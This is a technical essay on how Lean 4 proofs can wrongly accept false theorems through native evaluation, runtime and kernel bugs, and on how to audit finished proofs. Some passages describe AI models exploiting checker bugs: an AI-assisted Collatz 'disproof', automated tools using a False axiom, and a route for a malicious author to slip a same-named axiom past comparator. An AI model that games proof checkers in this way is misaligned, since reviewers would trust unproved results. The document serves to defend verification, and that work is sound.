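A function's compiled replacement can disagree with its definition without being faulty, because the two only need to agree on inputs that can actually occur. Lean's function for exact division takes two integers and a proof that the division leaves no remainder, and compiled code can rely on that guarantee. In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Rute (2025) asked for all known ways to prove False with `native_decide`. In one of his answers, Robin Arnez gave the function a false proof that 2 divides −1. The definition then gives −1 and the compiled code gives 0. But as Arnez conceded, someone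 who can prove that 2 divides −1 already has a contradiction.

The subtraction bug was in the code generator and involved no replacement annotation. Unsigned 64-bit arithmetic wraps below zero, so 0 − 1 should be 2⁶⁴ − 1. Irving (2025) reported in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* that the kernel gave this answer but `native_decide` gave 1. Böving observed that a one-line function taking x to 0 − x was enough to reproduce the bug. The compiler had apparently simplified 0 − x to x, which would be right for 0 + x.

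The problem probably came from an earlier repair to constant folding, an optimisation in which the compiler does arithmetic on known numbers in advance. According to the Lean Language Reference, constant folding had never run on unsigned machine integers, because of the way Lean encodes them, until this repair. Any mistake in its rules would have been harmless before then.

Irving found the bug through unit tests for an interval arithmetic library. Those tests had already caught one other fault in the compilation of 64-bit integers. Böving fixed the bug in under five hours, and the fix reached users about three weeks later in a release candidate of version 4.26.0. Böving also suggested fuzzing the code generator, which means running it on many random programs. Fichte and Szeider's test exercised one checker thoroughly, but a fault like this one can be in an operation that the checker never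 uses.

The number of definitions that compiled code has to match is still growing. Until August 2026 Lean's floating-point numbers had no definition in the logic, so no theorem about their values could clash with a computed result. The Lean Language Reference reports that the developers then added a logical model and validated it against the native implementation on test cases. People can now prove things about floating-point programs, but the model and the compiled code could disagree in cases the tests missed.

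### Input and output as pure functions

All these cases involved a mistake in a particular function. Lean's treatment of input and output caused a more general problem, because the compiled programs worked as intended and still contradicted the logic.

A function in Lean's logic always returns the same result for the same argument, but a program that asks for a random number can return a different result each time it runs. Lean therefore represents such a program as a function that takes the state of the outside world as an argument and returns a result together with a new state. Two requests for a random byte can then give different answers because the second request receives a different state from the first.

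This works only if code cannot construct a world itself and never uses the same world twice. Lean enforced neither condition. It defined the type of worlds, `IO.RealWorld`, as `Unit`, a type with a single value. Any ordinary function could construct that value, run an input or output program on it, and keep the result. Because there was only one world in the logic, such a program could have only one result there.

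Carneiro's *soundness bug* (October 2023) defines a Boolean constant that is true if a random byte is at least 128. In the logic the constant has one value, but the compiled code draws a new byte each time it runs. Two theorems make the kernel evaluate the constant natively, and they yield a contradiction if the first run returns false and the second returns true. This happens one time in four, so Carneiro advised rerunning the file until the contradiction appeared.

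In May 2025, Arnez gave Rute a version that did not depend on chance. Lean counts the work a computation has done so that it can stop computations that run too long. A program that reads this counter twice gets two different numbers. But Lean's logic has only one state of the world, so both readings start from the same state and must be equal. `native_decide` could therefore certify that the readings differ, while an ordinary tactic proved that they are equal. Rute found this the most interesting of the known methods because it fitted in one proof and used the usual tactics, with no new axioms or annotations.

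By July, Rute thought a new build of Lean had fixed the problem. Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at inlining (copying a function's body into the place that calls it), and that a slightly altered version of the exploit still worked. A test that repeats a known exploit can therefore start to pass even though the underlying fault remains.

#### Using a world twice

Even if a fix prevents users from creating worlds, they can still reuse one. Voss (2024), in *Semantics of IO don't match provable properties?*, wrote a program that prints "hello", returns to the world as it was before printing, and then prints "ok". Lean can prove that this program equals one that prints only "ok", because in the logic the first message leaves no trace. When Voss ran it, both messages appeared, because compiled code can't return to an earlier state of the world.

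Kyle Miller doubted that a cleverer compiler could remove the discrepancy by deleting the first message. A program might read a line of user input, then return to the world state from before it read the line, and still have the line. Lean lacks the usual remedy, an affine type system, which stops a program from using certain values more than once.

Carneiro therefore told Voss in 2025 that hiding the definition of `IO.RealWorld` would not be enough. Lean would also have to hide the function type of input and output programs, because people who can see that a program is a function can apply it to an old world.

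#### What the fix achieved

The developers chose the smaller change, which makes `IO.RealWorld` opaque, so Lean no longer accepts the value of `Unit` as a world. The Lean Language Reference lists it as number 9631 in the release of 14 October 2025. Morrison had proposed the same change in 2023, the day after Carneiro's report, and the source code had long contained a request for it in a comment.

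The change blocks the direct way to prove a false theorem using input and output. Cameron Zwarich, who worked on it, told Rute that the axiom report for the random-byte proof would now always include `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean inserts where part of a proof is missing or has failed. A program can still reuse a world that its caller passes in. But `native_decide` can't run a program that needs a world to be supplied, because it evaluates only expressions without free variables.

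Two other routes remained. The first uses `ST`, a second Lean type for programs whose only side effect is to change memory. An ordinary function may run an `ST` program and keep the result. Lean itself supplies the starting state, so hiding the type of worlds doesn't help. Parth Shastri pointed out to Rute that `ST` was problematic. The second route uses a replacement annotation, which lets anyone attach a program with side effects to a constant. Carneiro had shown in 2023 that this gives the same contradiction with every feature of Lean working as designed.

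According to the Lean Language Reference, a later release removed the world argument from compiled programs to make them faster, so the argument now exists only in the logic.

#### Why Lean has no axioms for memory cells

It might seem better to state as axioms how side effects behave, so that proofs and programs agree. For memory cells the obvious axioms may be contradictory, as Carneiro explained to Voss in 2024. The argument has four steps:

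1. Let r be a cell that holds values of some type α. For each value x there is a program set(x) that stores x in r.
2. A natural axiom says that reading r after running set(x) gives x. Different values then need different programs, so there are at least as many programs as values of α.
3. Lean puts no limit on what a cell may hold, so let α be the type of all properties of programs.
4. By Cantor's theorem, any collection has more properties than members, so there are more properties of programs than programs. This contradicts step 2.

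Carneiro called this "a bit handwavy" and had no proof of False, since Lean doesn't contain the axioms in question. But it suggests that the developers can't simply write those axioms down. They would have to restrict what a cell can hold, for instance to values that the program can encode in one fixed type. Carneiro had a small demonstration that did so.

### Proofs that showed no axiom

The most serious problem with the random-byte proof was that its axiom report was empty. At that time the report showed native evaluation only if a proof used `ofReduceBool` or its counterpart for numbers, and Carneiro's two theorems used `reduceBool` directly.

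Carneiro proposed turning `reduceBool` into an axiom. Morrison replied that the compiler has to be able to run it, and instead made it depend on a new axiom, `trustCompiler`, about two hours after Carneiro's first message. The axiom had one flaw, which was its statement:

```
axiom trustCompiler : False
```

Tomas Skrivan asked within the hour whether the axiom would work equally well if it asserted True instead of False. True is much better, because an axiom that asserts False proves every statement without running a program or finding a compiler bug. A few hours later Carneiro noticed that "the robots have discovered that this axiom is very effective". Morrison changed the statement to True, and the axiom reached users in a release candidate of version 4.2.0.

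A separate program, `lean4checker`, passes the finished proofs in a compiled file through Lean's kernel again. It had rejected the random-byte proof from the beginning. Morrison was content with this result and added the proof to the program's tests. Since the proof worked only a quarter of the time, the test had to build it repeatedly until it succeeded. But Timo Carlin-Burns found that `lean4checker` also rejected a harmless theorem about a constant defined as true. The program gave the kernel the definitions without their compiled code, so the kernel had nothing to run. Carneiro thought `lean4checker` should accept both proofs, with the axiom report showing what they depended on.

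Before version 4.23.0, Lean's axiom report also left out any axiom that was mentioned only by another axiom. The Lean Language Reference notes that the report for a theorem proved by `native_decide` could therefore omit `trustCompiler`. A script that searched only for that name would have missed such a theorem.

### Faults in the runtime system

Two reports from 2026 concern faults in Lean's runtime system, and only one of them led to a false theorem.

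kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in April on which a Claude agent attacked `lean-zip`, a compression library that other AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Sixteen fuzzing processes ran the library 105 million times in about 19 hours and found no memory fault in the verified code. They did find one in the runtime function that reserves space for arrays of bytes.

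For an array of n bytes, the function reserves n + 24 bytes, with the additional 24 for bookkeeping. The addition takes place in a 64-bit word, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it wraps round:

> (2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The program gets 23 bytes but treats the array as having room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. If it then reads a file into the array, the contents run past the end and overwrite the memory that follows. A 156-byte ZIP file that gives a false size for its contents was enough to trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

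The fault reported on kirancodes.me is in two input/output functions, one that reads files and one that gets random bytes. Since the change to `IO.RealWorld`, `native_decide` can't call them directly, so they offer no straightforward way to prove a false theorem. There might be indirect ways. Ordinary programs reserve memory with the same function that these two use, and might be able to request a size that wraps round. Code that reads a file during a build might also corrupt memory in the process where the kernel is running. Nobody has reported doing either, and overwriting memory at random will usually crash the program.

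*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a string misbehaved at extremely large positions. By definition, extracting one byte from far beyond the end of a string gives the empty string, but the compiled function returned the entire original. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, while `native_decide` certified that it was not. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a proof short enough for a screenshot, whereas Anthropic's genuine formalisation of the theorem takes 13 million lines.

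The company found the fault while testing a code-review procedure with GPT-5.6. The fault had two parts, a memory-safety problem and the wrong result. Böving proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the developers adopted it within roughly three hours. Arnez corrected the result five days later. The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and a release candidate of 4.34.0 has the correction.

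In this case, the new style of axiom report showed that the proof relied on native evaluation. Besides Lean's three standard axioms, it listed one with `_native.native_decide` in its name, which asserted a specific result about a specific string. A reader who doubted that axiom could have evaluated the same expression in the kernel and gotten the opposite result.

### Faults in the kernel's own arithmetic

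A fault in the fast arithmetic that the kernel uses for every proof does not show up in a proof's list of axioms. In *Contradiction?*, Himmel (2021) showed that a nightly build of Lean 4 accepted a one-line proof of False that depended on no axioms. Lean defines n mod 0 as n, so a library theorem states that 1 mod 0 = 1. But to save time, the kernel computed remainders with a C function that returned 0 when the divisor was 0, so it also accepted 1 mod 0 = 0.

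Carneiro found the faulty line seven minutes after the report, and found the same mistake in the version for large numbers. Himmel tried Lean's strictest trust setting, which made no difference. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, corrected the function the same day and said that the native versions of the kernel's arithmetic operations are part of the trusted code. The remainder function for negative and positive integers had a similar fault, but it could not affect an ordinary proof because the kernel doesn't call that function.

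Another case came up in 2025. Bhavik Mehta showed Rute a file that used `decide +kernel`, and no native evaluation, to prove that the square of a certain number is not zero. The number was zero, though its definition gave Lean no program for computing it. Powers are among the operations that the kernel passes to its large-number library, so the error was probably in the step that hands them over. The developers had a fix by the time Mehta described it. (The kernel has had bugs with no connection to arithmetic as well, such as the missing check behind *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*.)

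Faults of this kind are rarer than wrong replacements, but they do more damage, since avoiding `native_decide` is no protection.

### Soundness bug or false assumption

Lean's developers and users disagree about whether to call these failures soundness bugs. In 2023, Carneiro defined a soundness bug as a proof of False that the kernel accepts with no axioms beyond the three standard ones. By that definition, Himmel's remainder proof and the original random-byte proof were soundness bugs, because their axiom reports were empty. The array sum, the subtraction and the string fault were not, because the axiom report for each proof showed that it relied on compiled code. Trail of Bits likewise stressed that its discovery was not a problem with the kernel's soundness.

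Carneiro suggested the term "safety bug" for a mismatch within Lean's own compiled code. Such a mismatch matters even to people who never use `native_decide`, because it breaks the guarantee that ordinary Lean code can't corrupt memory. When a proof shows that an index lies within an array, compiled code omits the check at run time. If the index is 0 by definition but the compiled program computes 6, the program reads past the end of a three-element array.

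Carneiro held users responsible for bad replacements they write themselves. On this view, anyone who relies on `reduceBool` in effect accepts every `implemented_by` annotation as an axiom, and someone who adds a false axiom cannot complain when `False` follows. Yaël Dillies took the same view in a discussion prompted by *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), which proposed a way to replace `native_decide` proofs. Dillies described `native_decide` as an axiom scheme, a template for many axioms, that amounts to trusting all the non-Lean implementations of the functions involved.

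Summing up Carneiro's discussion, Joachim Breitner wrote that native evaluation was expected, though not intended, to be inconsistent. Carneiro objected that nobody expects this, although contradictions from native evaluation are considerably more frequent than real soundness bugs. Breitner had meant only that a new contradiction would surprise no one. The argument affected a betting market on whether Lean's kernel was unsound. Breitner concluded that the market should still resolve to "no" because `lean4checker` had never accepted the proof.

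By May 2025 Carneiro's own wording was harsher. Carneiro told Voss that the compiler was "unsound by design", and that Lean's complete list of axioms was too, because it includes `sorryAx`, which proves anything. On this view, an inconsistent list is harmless as long as Lean records which axioms each proof uses.

In GasStationManager's discussion, Thomas Bloom asked whether a tactic that sometimes proves false things undermines the entire point of Lean. Kevin Buzzard answered that it is easy to cheat with `native_decide` but also easy not to, and that an honest user gets calculations about as reliable as Python's. Böving said that the tactic suits people who run their own decision procedure and don't let third parties add code to it.

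These answers are reasonable for honest authors, but an honest author can still rely on a mismatch by accident. Between the end of October 2025 and September 2026, users reported three mismatches that let them prove False with ordinary functions on numbers, arrays and strings. None needed input or output, or an annotation from the author of the proof. The term "false assumptions" correctly identifies where the fault lies, and the axiom report will reveal it, but a theorem that depends on one of these mismatches is unproved whatever we call them.

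Native evaluation can also go wrong when neither the compiler nor the logic contains a mistake. Hernández (2025), in *Cardinality model incompatible with Lean compiler*, added an axiom saying that two types are equal whenever their elements correspond one to one. Lean's logic can't refute this axiom, because types can be interpreted so that only their number of elements matters. Hernández then built a copy of the natural numbers in which 0 and 1 count as the same number. The copy still corresponds one to one with the ordinary naturals, so the two types are equal by the axiom. Lean therefore allows a value to pass from one to the other.

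Compiled code does nothing when a value changes type in this way. The 0 and the 1 in the copy have different bit patterns, which are then read as the ordinary numbers 0 and 1. `native_decide` therefore certified that the results differ, although equal inputs must give equal results. The compiler behaved as any programmer would want. Accepting native evaluation therefore means accepting certain facts about how Lean stores data, and these can conflict with an axiom that was harmless before. When Mirek Olšák argued in GasStationManager's discussion that `native_decide` should eventually become trusted, Weiyi Wang raised this incompatibility and asked how anyone would remember to check for the next one. Olšák was willing to give up the interpretation of types by size, but Wang's point was that nobody has a list of the other assumptions built into the compiler.

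## Auditing a finished proof for native evaluation

Nobody can list every assumption built into Lean's compiler, so someone who receives a finished proof will want to know whether it depends on the compiler at all. Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks: the check marks in the editor, the axiom report, a replay with a program called `lean4checker`, and a judging program called comparator, which can also call independent checkers. A natively evaluated proof fares differently at each step, and in three cases the outcome changed when Lean 4.29 began to record each native computation as a separate axiom:

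| Check | Native proof, up to Lean 4.28 | Native proof, since Lean 4.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Editor check marks | appear as usual | appear as usual |
| Axiom report | `trustCompiler`, however many computations there are | one `_native` axiom for each computation |
| `lean4checker` | can't check the proof | takes the axiom as given and checks the rest |
| comparator, permitting only the standard axioms | rejects the proof | rejects the proof |
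| nanoda | can't check the proof | checks the rest, if the user permits the axiom |

The number of these checks a reader needs depends on who wrote the proof. The manual calls a proof attempt honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof. An honest file and the tactics it uses may contain mistakes, but the file has no code that serves only to get round the system, such as the debugging option that makes Lean skip the kernel. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. The manual counts AI-generated proofs as malicious until somebody has reviewed them. This is a precaution. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

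A reader checking an honest proof can go through the checks in order and stop when satisfied. The manual recommends always using comparator for a possibly malicious proof, and the reader should start there. Building a file runs the author's code, which could alter other files on the computer, including the reader's own copy of the statement. Comparator's guarantee therefore holds only if the reader hasn't already compiled the file, for instance by opening it in an editor to look at the check marks.

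### Check marks and the axiom report

Two blue check marks appear next to a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. They mean the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms Lean has loaded, whatever those axioms are. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits had both marks. A theorem also gets them if it relies on an unproved lemma in another file.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms behind the theorem and everything it depends on. Here is an invented report for a project on Lean 4.30, with one entry of each important kind:

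```
'main_theorem' depends on axioms:
  [propext,
   Classical.choice,
   Quot.sound,
   sorryAx,
   Lean.trustCompiler,
   small_case._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
```

The first three entries are Lean's standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has one. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when the user forms a quotient, as when clock arithmetic treats 1 and 13 as the same hour. Most of Lean's mathematics library uses these axioms, and ideally the report lists no others.

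`sorryAx` means that a proof is missing in `main_theorem` or in something it cites, so `main_theorem` is unproved whatever the other entries are.

`Lean.trustCompiler` indicates native evaluation by the old mechanism. It doesn't show how many computations ran or what they computed, so the reader has to find them in the source. In Lean 4.29 to 4.34, `native_decide` no longer produced this entry, but a proof could still call `reduceBool` directly. Before 4.23, the report could omit `trustCompiler`, so a reader of an old report should also look for `ofReduceBool` and `ofReduceNat`.

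The last entry is an axiom from a single native computation. Its name begins with `small_case`, the theorem in which the computation took place. `main_theorem` uses that theorem directly or indirectly. The reader can print the axiom to see what it asserts, then decide whether to believe it or test it.

Any other name belongs to an axiom somebody declared by hand, and the theorem holds only if that axiom does. The safest way to read a report is to question every axiom except the three standard ones, rather than to look for `_native`, because a hostile author can give an axiom any name. Such an author can also redefine Lean's commands, as Carneiro did with `bv_decide`, so `#print axioms` output from the author's file is weak evidence.

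### Why a text search is not enough

Searching the source files for `native_decide` can miss other uses of native evaluation. It doesn't find `decide +native`, which is the same tactic under another name, or `bv_decide`, which often runs a program natively. According to Lean's manual for earlier versions, a proof could also apply `ofReduceBool` directly. A user can also write a new tactic that does any of these things under a name an auditor wouldn't think to search for.

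A search of one project also misses whatever the project imports. Suppose the whole proof is

```
theorem main : P := library_lemma
```

and `library_lemma`, in another package, uses `bv_decide` on a hard case. The project's own files contain nothing suspicious, but the axiom report for `main` includes the axiom. The opposite error is possible too, because the word may occur only in a comment, or in a test that no theorem uses.

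Axiom reports never list replacement annotations, but a text search can find them. Once the report shows that a proof used native evaluation, the reader can search the project and its libraries for `implemented_by`, `extern` and `csimp` to find out which functions the compiler replaced.

### Replaying the proof with lean4checker

`lean4checker` rechecks the definitions and proofs in a compiled file with Lean's kernel. This catches theorems that a tactic has added to the file without sending them to the kernel, and certain bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has checked. With the `--fresh` option, it also rechecks the imported files.

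Before Lean 4.29, the replay also tested for native evaluation, because `lean4checker` has no access to the compiler. Since 4.29, a proof that uses native evaluation contains an axiom instead, and an axiom has no proof to replay. A successful run therefore no longer shows that a theorem avoids native evaluation, so checking for it now requires the axiom report too.

`lean4checker` is a good defence against simple cheating but not against a skilled attacker. It does not validate the format of the compiled files, so a file with invalid pointers could interfere with the program that reads it.

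### comparator and its list of permitted axioms

To use comparator, the reader writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The author submits a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, the program then takes these steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can change on the computer.
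2. It exports the finished definitions and proofs, so that it never has to load a compiled file that an attacker may have tampered with.
3. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a list of permitted names.
5. It passes the exported proof through Lean's kernel.

With the `--paranoid` option, which the current manual recommends for possibly malicious proofs, several independently written kernels check the proof as well.

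The list in the documentation's example contains only the three standard axioms. With this setting, comparator rejects any proof that uses native evaluation, in both old and new versions of Lean. Comparator is the first check in the series that enforces a rule about native evaluation instead of leaving the decision to the reader, as the axiom report does.

A reader willing to accept one particular computation might add the name of its axiom to the list of permitted axioms. This is risky because the list identifies axioms only by name. Suppose it permits `main._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. In an honest solution, that axiom states that a certain program returned true. A malicious solution could declare an axiom with the same name that states False, then prove the theorem from it in one line. Comparator compares the theorem's statement with the challenge, but its documentation doesn't describe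 such a comparison for an axiom that appears only in the proof.

Permitting every name that contains `_native` would be worse, since an attacker could add as many axioms as they liked. Permitting only exact names is safe only if the reader also inspects what each axiom asserts. It is also inconvenient, because the names depend on those of the author's theorems. Guo and colleagues' proof of the Vasc inequality would need 1,215 of them.

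None of these checks can establish that the challenge states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, but a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem can also be true and much easier to prove. Some Lean files don't include the main result. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

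### lake check

De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, introduced `lake check`, a simpler command for authors who want to recheck their own projects. The command, new in Lean 4.35, exports a whole project and checks it with a stand-alone version of the official kernel inside a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean (the kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean) and two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron. A later section covers the correctness proofs of these two newer kernels. The option also runs a build of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program when memory becomes corrupted so that it can't return a wrong answer.

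`lake check` needs no challenge file, so it can't verify that the project proves the statement a reader has in mind. It is meant to find proofs that a kernel should have rejected, and a native axiom has no proof for any kernel to reject. After a clean run with every kernel, the reader still needs the axiom report or comparator to find native evaluation.

### What an independent checker can do with a native proof

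In January 2026, the daily nanoda check of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, permitted four axioms: the three standard ones and `trustCompiler`. No theorem in Mathlib used native evaluation, although the fourth axiom seems to permit it, and Hanson asked why it was there. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, explained that Lean's core files defined `reduceBool` and `reduceNat` with a reference to `trustCompiler`. Every Mathlib file imports those definitions, and nanoda checks them like any others, so it encountered the axiom.

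Permitting `trustCompiler` did no harm, because the axiom's statement is just `True`. A proof by `native_decide` would still have failed. It also needed `ofReduceBool`, which wasn't permitted, and checking it required running compiled code, which nanoda couldn't do.

Under the old design, an independent checker could reject a native proof but couldn't check the parts that didn't involve the compiler. Now it can check those parts. For the Vasc inequality, nanoda could confirm that the 1,215 axioms imply the inequality, but it couldn't confirm the axioms themselves. The reader would still have to test the axioms, which are explicit statements about the results of programs. That task is much more definite than deciding whether to trust a compiler, and it doesn't require knowing how the rest of the proof works.

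### Auditing a whole library

An axiom report covers one theorem, but a large library may have thousands that other people will want to use. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, audited every declaration in Blanc, a 725,186-line Lean library. Blanc proves facts about programs on the Ethereum blockchain, working with the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) bytecode that Ethereum runs. AI agents wrote the proofs about these programs in fifteen days under Baek's direction, building on earlier work.

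The audit rests on a simple rule. Lean calls every named definition, theorem or axiom a constant. If the type or body of a constant c mentions the constants d₁, …, dₖ, then

> axioms(c) = own(c) ∪ axioms(d₁) ∪ … ∪ axioms(dₖ)

where own(c) is {c} if c is itself an axiom and is empty otherwise. Baek's script followed these mentions from all 102,116 constants in the library's 1,484 modules and reached only the three standard axioms. Native evaluation always brings in another axiom, so this one result rules it out everywhere in the library, along with missing proofs and custom axioms.

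`#print axioms` is supposed to compute the same set for a single constant, but Baek did not rely on it because it can miss axioms that a proof reaches through data types from imported files. Baek had reported this as issue 15226, which was still open in October 2026. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute had already advised against building a checking tool on `#print axioms` because it is user-interface code and may have bugs.

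The script shows which axioms the proofs use but doesn't check the proofs. To check them, Baek replayed every module through `leanchecker`, the replay program that now comes with Lean. Baek had to name two modules explicitly because they weren't among the imports of the library's root file, and an audit that only followed those imports would have missed them. The replay used Lean's own kernel, so it could find proofs that had skipped the kernel but not bugs in the kernel. It also didn't cover Mathlib or Lean's core library.

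Baek did rely on compiled code outside the proofs. The theorems are about a formal model of Ethereum, and Baek tested the model by running it on 34,205 official test cases. A compiler bug could have let an inaccurate model pass these tests, so anyone applying the theorems to the real Ethereum has to trust the compiler to some extent. The axiom report correctly omits the tests, because such a bug couldn't have made Lean accept a false theorem about the model.

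In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code to audit an even larger project, the AI-written proof from November 2026, which has 175,187 modules. One test confirmed that no module outside Lean's core library declares an axiom. `native_decide` and `bv_decide` have to declare one whenever they rely on a native result, so this test rules out both tactics.

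The test has a small gap. The project used Lean 4.33.1, whose core library still contained `trustCompiler`, so a theorem could have called `reduceBool` without declaring anything new. Two other results close the gap. The axiom reports for the five main theorems list only the standard axioms, and nanoda, which can't run `reduceBool`, accepted the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

Checks on this scale can still be hard to repeat. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory during the build. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB. De Moura says that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that the current way of running independent checkers doesn't scale to projects that large.

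### Kernels have bugs too

Someone who finds no native evaluation in a proof still has to trust a kernel, and people found an unusual number of bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026. A defender of `native_decide` might ask why anyone should be strict about the compiler when the kernel isn't reliable either.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first bug of the series, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already do this in cruder ways, and comparator wasn't affected.

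The second bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" with no missing steps, produced with the help of AI. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug as issue 14576.

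De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the fault to nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. For such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type took an argument that its contents never mentioned, the argument disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an ill-typed expression there and derive False. Ordinary Lean source couldn't do this, because the elaborator also checks the argument, so the proof had to send its definition directly to the kernel.

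Nanoda did check that argument, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying the type name in an expression that extracts a field from a record. The disproof had an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel ignored. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report on Lean's kernel, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

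Lean's developers had a fix for issue 14576 within an hour of the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notice for the corrected version, acknowledged that the bug worked even against comparator and urged users to update nanoda too. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied this part of its design, so checking a proof with both gives less protection than checking it with two independently designed kernels.

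Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes, and nanoda already handled all six cases correctly. Not every case allowed a proof of False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies only one of the six as a soundness bug that could have got past comparator without an independent checker.

Selsam's models found three more routes to False in August, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes. Nanoda's record on the main bugs of the summer is good but not perfect:

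| Issue or fix | Fault | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 14576 | the kernel left an argument unchecked | accepted by an outdated version, rejected by the current one |
| 14806 | answers to conversion questions depended on earlier questions | rejected the false proofs |
| 14807 | the kernel treated an undecided case as "not a proposition" | accepted the false proof |
| 14838 | a counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | unaffected |

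Fault 14806 came from an optimisation in Lean's kernel. Lean's conversion test never wrongly accepts two expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise that they are. It can therefore accept A = B and B = C but fail on A = C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, so after accepting the first two equations it would also accept the third. Whether it accepted an equation could therefore depend on what it had checked earlier, and a proof of False exploited this using a carefully built data type.

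Fault 14807 let an invalid proof past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise two equal proofs could yield the numbers 0 and 1. The kernel prevents this by checking whether a type is a proposition. When it couldn't determine this, it treated the type as not a proposition and allowed the extraction. The developers believe that lean4lean rejects the invalid proof.

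Fault 14838 was in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel's own code. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when nothing needs it. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make it wrap around. Lean then freed an object still in use, and the attacker could use the resulting memory corruption to prove False. Compiled programs run by `native_decide` depend on the same runtime. Nanoda doesn't, because Bailey wrote it in Rust.

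### Rechecking a proof and repeating a computation

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks that independent checkers offer little protection. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He likened stored proof terms to a spare car that the driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare won't start either. Systems such as HOL Light store no proof terms and have much smaller kernels. Their developers construct recursive functions and data types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so mistakes there can't make the logic inconsistent.

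The point about small kernels is strong, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature that HOL Light keeps out of its kernel. Paulson's claim about independent checkers looks weaker after the summer's searches. He was writing two days after the report of issue 14576, before de Moura published the results of Selsam's first search. It may still be true that no one has discovered a kernel bug by noticing that an independent checker disagreed with the kernel, since in these cases people or models were deliberately looking for bugs. But a reader deciding whether to believe a proof needs the checker to reject false proofs, and nanoda rejected them for most of the bugs.

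Proof terms also help when the proof's author may be hostile. In an LCF-style system without proof terms, a theorem exists only inside the running program, along with whatever code the author has loaded. De Moura points out that a system with proof terms can export them, so the kernel can check them in a separate process that the author's code can't reach.

The main difference with native evaluation is how much work it takes to check a proof independently. Anyone can pass an ordinary proof term to another kernel without the author's help, and the same kernel works for every proof. Kumar's disproof succeeded only because it exploited two unrelated bugs in two programs at once. A single mismatch between compiled code and the logic can make a native axiom false, and more kernels won't catch the error because they all accept the axiom without checking it. Checking the axiom requires running the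 computation again with a different evaluator.

Repeating the computation with a second evaluator is sometimes easy. Lean's kernel can do it if the computation is small, and Guo and colleagues' Python programs checked their certificates in seconds. But somebody has to write such a program for each new checker, and it may share a component with the first evaluator. For example, compiled Lean code, Lean's kernel and many other mathematical programs all use GMP for large numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lean 4.34 requires GMP 6.3.0 or later because earlier versions have bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases.

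Ordinary users are also much less likely to run into the kernel bugs. The three August faults all required a deliberately constructed input, and issue 14576 required code that bypassed the elaborator. By contrast, the errors in array sums and 64-bit subtraction affected functions that people use in normal programs. Using `native_decide` doesn't avoid the kernel's bugs, because the kernel still checks the rest of the proof, so a fault in either the kernel or native evaluation can cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

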